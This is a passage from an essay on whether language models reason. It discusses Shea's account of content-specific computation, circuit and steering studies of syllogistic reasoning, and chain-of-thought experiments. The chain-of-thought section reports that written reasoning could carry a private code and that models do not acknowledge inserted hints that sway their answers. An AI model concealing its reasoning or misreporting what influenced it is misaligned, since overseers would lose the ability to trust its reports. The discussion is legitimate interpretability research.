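Shea (2023), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, provides terms for this difference. He calls a step in a computation faithful to content if true inputs lead to outputs that are true, or at least likely to be. A step is content-specific if it is faithful only because of the particular contents at its input and output. For example, someone may go straight from "this is a whale" to "this is a mammal" without thinking that all whales are mammals. The step works because of facts about whales, so learning it doesn't teach a person or machine what to conclude from "this is a parrot".

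His example of a non-content-specific step is "All sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow, therefore Abe flies." If we replace "sparrow" with "robin", the thinker can draw the new conclusion in the same way. The thinker's representations of sparrows and flying still have content, but the step would be equally reliable with other contents. So Shea's distinction is different from the contrast between syntax and semantics, as four cases show:

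| | Marks that mean nothing to the system | Representations with content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content-specific | The zoo's computer replaces "elephant" with "animal" | A thinker goes straight from "whale" to "mammal" |
| Non-content-specific | A machine derives R*a* by detachment | A thinker concludes that Abe flies |

A content-specific step can also produce a formally valid argument, as when a machine has learned by rote to follow "Fred is an elephant" with "Fred is an elephant or an aardvark".

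According to Shea, people use both kinds of step, and each has drawbacks. Content-specific steps are quick, but a system needs a great deal of experience to learn them, and they don't help with a new subject. A general procedure works on new subjects, but something has to select the premises to apply it to, which is the problem of relevance that troubled Fodor.

Shea regards the kind of step a neural network takes as an empirical question. He applies the distinction to patterns of activity across many of a network's units. The arithmetic in each unit and the physics of the chip always follow common principles, so examining them can't settle the question. The evidence he cites suggests that most steps in image-classifying networks are content-specific, with different arrangements of edges leading to different shapes. He also mentions signs that some parts of language models do more general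 work, such as tracking which expressions refer to the same thing. Since his article appeared online in 2021, researchers have looked inside language models in much more detail.

### A circuit for syllogisms

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million weights. They gave it texts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and checked whether it gave C a higher score than B. They wanted to find a circuit, a small set of attention heads that accounts for the model's performance.

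Their main method was activation patching. They changed the second B to another letter, so that the premises no longer linked A to C. Then they ran the model on the changed text while replacing the output of one component at a time with its output from the original text. If this restored the model's preference for C, the component was probably helping to connect the premises. They found a process with four stages:

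1. Early heads favour B, because the text has already contained "All A are B" and they tend to repeat it.
2. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises.
3. One head, the tenth in layer 11, lowers the score of the repeated letter.
4. Later heads carry C to the last position, where it becomes the prediction.

The model's performance fell when Kim and colleagues disabled the heads in this circuit. When they disabled all the other heads instead, the circuit alone restored the original performance. The circuit also worked when they replaced letters with numbers, or "all … are" with "each … is".

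When the arguments used ordinary words instead of letters, the model still needed the circuit. The circuit was enough for arguments with true premises, but not for those with false premises, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond." In another test, Kim and colleagues changed only the subject of the argument, such as "pilots", which should not affect whether "blond" scores higher than "people". The average effect on the gap between the two scores was 0.00 with letters and 0.66 with words, though the effect with words varied a lot from one argument to another. They conclude that heads carrying knowledge of the world interfere with the circuit.

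When the terms are letters, the circuit does not seem content-specific, because it treats all letters alike. But it may not implement a rule of logic. A procedure that suppresses the repeated term would also complete "All B are A. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with C, which does not follow. Kim and colleagues tested 15 forms of syllogism, all valid, so their results do not show whether the circuit would make this mistake. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for the four forms on which the model scored at least 60 per cent. The model scored only 4 per cent on the hardest form.

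Similar patterns appeared in several other models, the largest with about 1.5 billion weights. In the larger versions of GPT-2, more heads contributed and the process was harder to isolate.

### Roles that any word can fill

To carry out the inference about Abe for any kind of bird, a system must treat "sparrow" and "robin" as occupants of the same role. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that do something like this in Llama3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. The model had to continue a pattern. Given "cup lamp cup", "tree shoe tree" and "moon fish", it should answer "moon", because the pattern is ABA. With "cup lamp lamp" and "tree shoe shoe" as the examples, the pattern is ABB and the answer is "fish". Yang and colleagues chose the words at random, so the model could not get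 the answer from associations between particular words. It was right 95 per cent of the time.

They identified three groups of attention heads:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the words in each example and mark the last one as an A or a B.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use the sequence of As and Bs to predict which should come next.
- Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the word that has that role in the unfinished example.

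To check that the first two groups represented roles rather than words, Yang and colleagues used pairs of examples such as "cup lamp cup" and "lamp cup cup". Both end in "cup", but "cup" is the A in the first and the B in the second. Copying a head's output from one text into the other pushed the model towards the answer that fit the pattern of the text it was copied from. When they disabled the most important heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Disabling the least important heads in the same layers had that effect only after almost all the heads were disabled.

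This is good evidence of a process in a fairly large model that is not specific to particular content. Its bearing on logic is less clear, since continuing a pattern does not require working out which conclusions follow from which premises. The roles were also not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups retained some information about the specific words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain some of the effects of content on models' reasoning.

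Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked why such heads develop. They trained small models from scratch on the same two patterns, with one complete example in each problem. They then altered the internal representation of the example's last word to switch its role between A and B. The flip rate is the percentage of problems in which the model then gave the answer for the other pattern.

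| Training data | Flip rate |
| --- | --- |
| 200 different problems | near 0 |
| 100,000 different problems | 100 |
| Vocabulary of 100 words, 2 patterns | 5 |
| Vocabulary of 100 words, 10 patterns | 95 |

In another experiment, each word in the training data appeared only as an A or only as a B, so the models could learn each word's role. They were nearly always right on new problems that kept to this arrangement, but the flip rate was close to zero. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, models with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while those with much larger vocabularies still succeeded. The models that failed had learned the words' roles rather than the pattern.

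The design of the network mattered much less than the data. Even a simple network without attention reached a flip rate of 100 per cent. But the small models reproduced only the first of the three groups of heads in Llama3-70B, and applied the pattern to the new example differently.

### How belief affects a verdict of validity

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied ten models with 4 billion to 32 billion weights. They gave the models 1,280 syllogisms to judge valid or invalid, and separate statements to judge true or false. Just before a model answers, its internal numbers at the last position in the text form a vector. They subtracted the average vector for "invalid" from the average for "valid" to get a direction that corresponds to the verdict "valid". They found a direction for "true" in the same way.

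In the two models the paper discusses most, the directions for "valid" and "true" were similar, scoring between 0.48 and 0.64 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Directions for two other judgements, such as whether a request was harmless, had little similarity to the one for "valid". Adding the direction for "true" to some of the late layers could change a verdict from "invalid" to "valid". Models in which the two directions were more similar also tended to have larger content effects.

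One explanation is that the models confuse validity with truth. They could have learned this from their training text, since people seldom write valid arguments with false premises. But "valid" and "true" are also both words of approval, so the models may instead have a general direction for approval. The other judgements that Bertolazzi and colleagues used for comparison do not rule this out.

Researchers can also use such directions to reduce the bias, a technique called activation steering. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tried it on eight models with 1 to 9 billion weights. They recorded a model's internal vectors on 2,400 syllogisms and subtracted the average for its wrong answers from the average for its right ones. Then they added a multiple of the result while the model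 judged new syllogisms:

new vector = old vector + *α* × (average when right − average when wrong)

The number *α* sets the direction and strength of the push. At the best setting, the accuracy of a Llama model with 1 billion weights rose from 58.2 to 73.6 per cent, and its content effect fell from 44.0 to 6.4. However, the measure of this effect, like SemEval's, also counts a general tendency to answer "valid" or "invalid". Negative values of *α* generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and positive values on invalid ones. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from correcting that tendency rather than from reducing the influence of belief.

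No single value of *α* helped a Llama model with 3 billion weights. For this model, Valentino and colleagues stored the vectors of the training arguments, each labelled valid or invalid. For each new argument, their program found the stored vectors most like the new one and chose the sign of *α* by their majority label. Accuracy rose from 77.8 to 92.6 per cent. This gain was partly due to the correct labels, which people had supplied. But the method could work only if the model's vectors already differed between valid and invalid arguments, so they contained information about validity that the model's answers did not fully reflect.

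Steering can make a model less accurate on other tasks. The vector that reduced the content effect in a Gemma model with 9 billion weights also lowered its accuracy on another test of deduction, from 62.2 to 52.2 per cent. Reducing the content effect does not necessarily make a model more logical. Bertolazzi and colleagues used a different vector to cut the effect in Qwen2.5-32B from 34.8 to 7.2 points, but accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on whether the conclusion was believable.

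### What written steps contribute

Models often do better if they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B with and without these steps. The table shows the percentage of each kind of syllogism that the model judged correctly.

| Kind of argument | Answer only | With written steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid, believable | 100.0 | 98.7 |
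| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9 | 93.1 |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5 | 86.6 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0 | 100.0 |

With written steps, the influence of belief fell from about 35 points to about 10. But across the ten models, the directions for "valid" and "true" were about as similar with written steps as without them. The steps therefore seem to have reduced the bias other than by making these directions less similar.

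The extra tokens might help because of the information they contain, as lines 3 and 4 helped in the derivation of R*a*, or because each one gives the model another round of calculation. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard and whose memory is wiped every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word. Only the words on the board carry over to the next interval, but they need not record everything the person worked out, and they could be in a private code. For example, a process that calculates 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and subtract ten whenever it read a number back. The process would work correctly, but an observer who took the written numbers at face value would misunderstand them.

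In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the steps have to be relevant. They trained models with about 380 million weights to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. One group learned from the solutions alone. A second also learned to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving the path. A third learned from mazes with the correct solution but the search steps for a different maze. The table gives the percentage of new mazes each model solved, all of the type it had trained on.

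| Training | Mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solutions only | 10.0 | not reported |
| Correct steps | 79.9 | 56.2 |
| Swapped steps | 83.3 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped steps never wrote a valid search for the maze they were given, but they did at least as well as the models trained on correct steps. Even the models trained on correct steps sometimes solved a maze after writing an invalid search. Further training that rewarded correct solutions raised one model's score on cave-like mazes from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its correct solutions that came after a valid search fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

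These results show that steps unrelated to the problem can improve a model's answers, but not that steps work this way in every model. A model trained only on irrelevant steps would not improve its answers by relying on their content. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only a small fraction of the steps, performance fell, and it recovered as they swapped more. They infer that consistency matters more than correctness, but we would also expect the initial fall if models trained mostly on correct steps use the information in them.

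*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) proposes three conditions for evidence that written steps contribute to a model's answer through their content. Changing a relevant step should change the answer. Adding the same amount of computation without the content should help less. The model should not have reached its answer internally before writing the steps.

Several studies bear on the first two conditions:

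- *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing everything except numbers and symbols from a model's working made little difference. What mattered was a record of the intermediate results, and on some multiplication problems even special tokens standing for whole numbers served as well as ordinary digits.
- *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares the effect of content with that of length, and concludes that content is what matters.
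- *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting hints into the written reasoning of three models, including DeepSeek-R1. The inserted text influenced the answers, although the models did not acknowledge it.

The experiment with hints resembles the test proposed earlier for whether a model's assessment of an argument affects its conclusion, but a negative result in such a test is hard to interpret. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could still recover the right answer from other steps after researchers altered or deleted an important one, because written reasoning repeats itself. An unchanged answer therefore does not prove that the model did not use the altered step.

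So in at least some models the information in the steps matters, even if the English wording often does not. This does not show that the model understands the steps. The machine that derived R*a* only matched marks, yet replacing line 3 of its derivation with an irrelevant formula would also have prevented it from reaching line 5. Nor do experiments on written steps show whether the vectors have original meaning.

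### "Inference" without "reasoning"

The computer scientist Bertram Højer argues in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* that what these models do should be called "inference" rather than "reasoning". He finds that reasoning is usually defined as thinking in a logical and systematic way. A language model, by contrast, is a Markov kernel, a function that takes an input and assigns a probability to each possible output. The input is the text so far, up to some maximum length, and the output is the next token. Training makes the model's probabilities resemble those in its training text but does not require them to obey logic. On this view, apparently logical behaviour reflects regularities in the text.

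Højer proposes two ways to measure how closely a model approximates logic. Let κ(*y* | *x*) be the probability the model gives to *y* after the text *x*.

- If *y* follows from *x* by a rule such as detachment, then κ(*y* | *x*) should be at least 1 − *δ*, for some small *δ*.
- If a change to *x* makes no logical difference, the model's probabilities should change by no more than some small amount *ε*.

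A perfect logician would have *δ* and *ε* both equal to zero. Suppose a model gives "animal" a probability of 0.95 after the premises about Fred, but 0.80 when the name is Bob. The first probability means *δ* is at least 0.05, and the difference of 0.15 means *ε* is at least 0.15.

The content effects in these models fit Højer's claim that their logic is only approximate, but it does not follow that they have no logical mechanisms. Describing a model as a Markov kernel does not show that it lacks rules of logic either, because a Markov kernel specifies how probable each output is for a given input, not how the system arrives at it. Prover9, a theorem prover that applies rules of logic, is also a Markov kernel when it runs on a computer with limited memory, since it gives one output a probability of 1 and all others 0.

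Experiments that examine the inside of models are more informative. Højer planned to train small models on artificial data with a controlled logical structure, and Li and Webb have since done something similar with simple patterns. Their results support his view that the data matter, because models trained on varied data learned to represent roles, while those trained on restricted data relied on particular words. But when the data were varied enough, the models learned an internal mechanism from the regularities that also worked for new words. A network may therefore learn a general procedure from statistical regularities in its training data, so the two explanations do not always compete.

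Højer's definition of reasoning would also exclude the Plymouth students if it required perfect consistency, because their *ε* was well above zero. If approximate consistency is enough, a model might qualify too, depending on how close it comes and what process it uses. None of the experiments described here examined the internal workings of a model as capable as those that proved new theorems in 2026, so the results may understate how general such procedures have become.

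Højer's choice of the word "inference" also raises a difficulty. He prefers it because it has a precise use in statistics, where it means passing from a sample of data to a generalisation, and because in machine learning it usually means much the same as "prediction". Philosophers use the word more strictly, and an inference that satisfies Boghossian's taking condition requires as much of the thinker as anything Højer calls reasoning. In the statistical sense, a model makes an inference both when it continues "once upon a" with "time" and when it completes the argument about Abe with "flies". Asking whether the model reached "flies" by a procedure that would work equally well for robins requires a narrower word.
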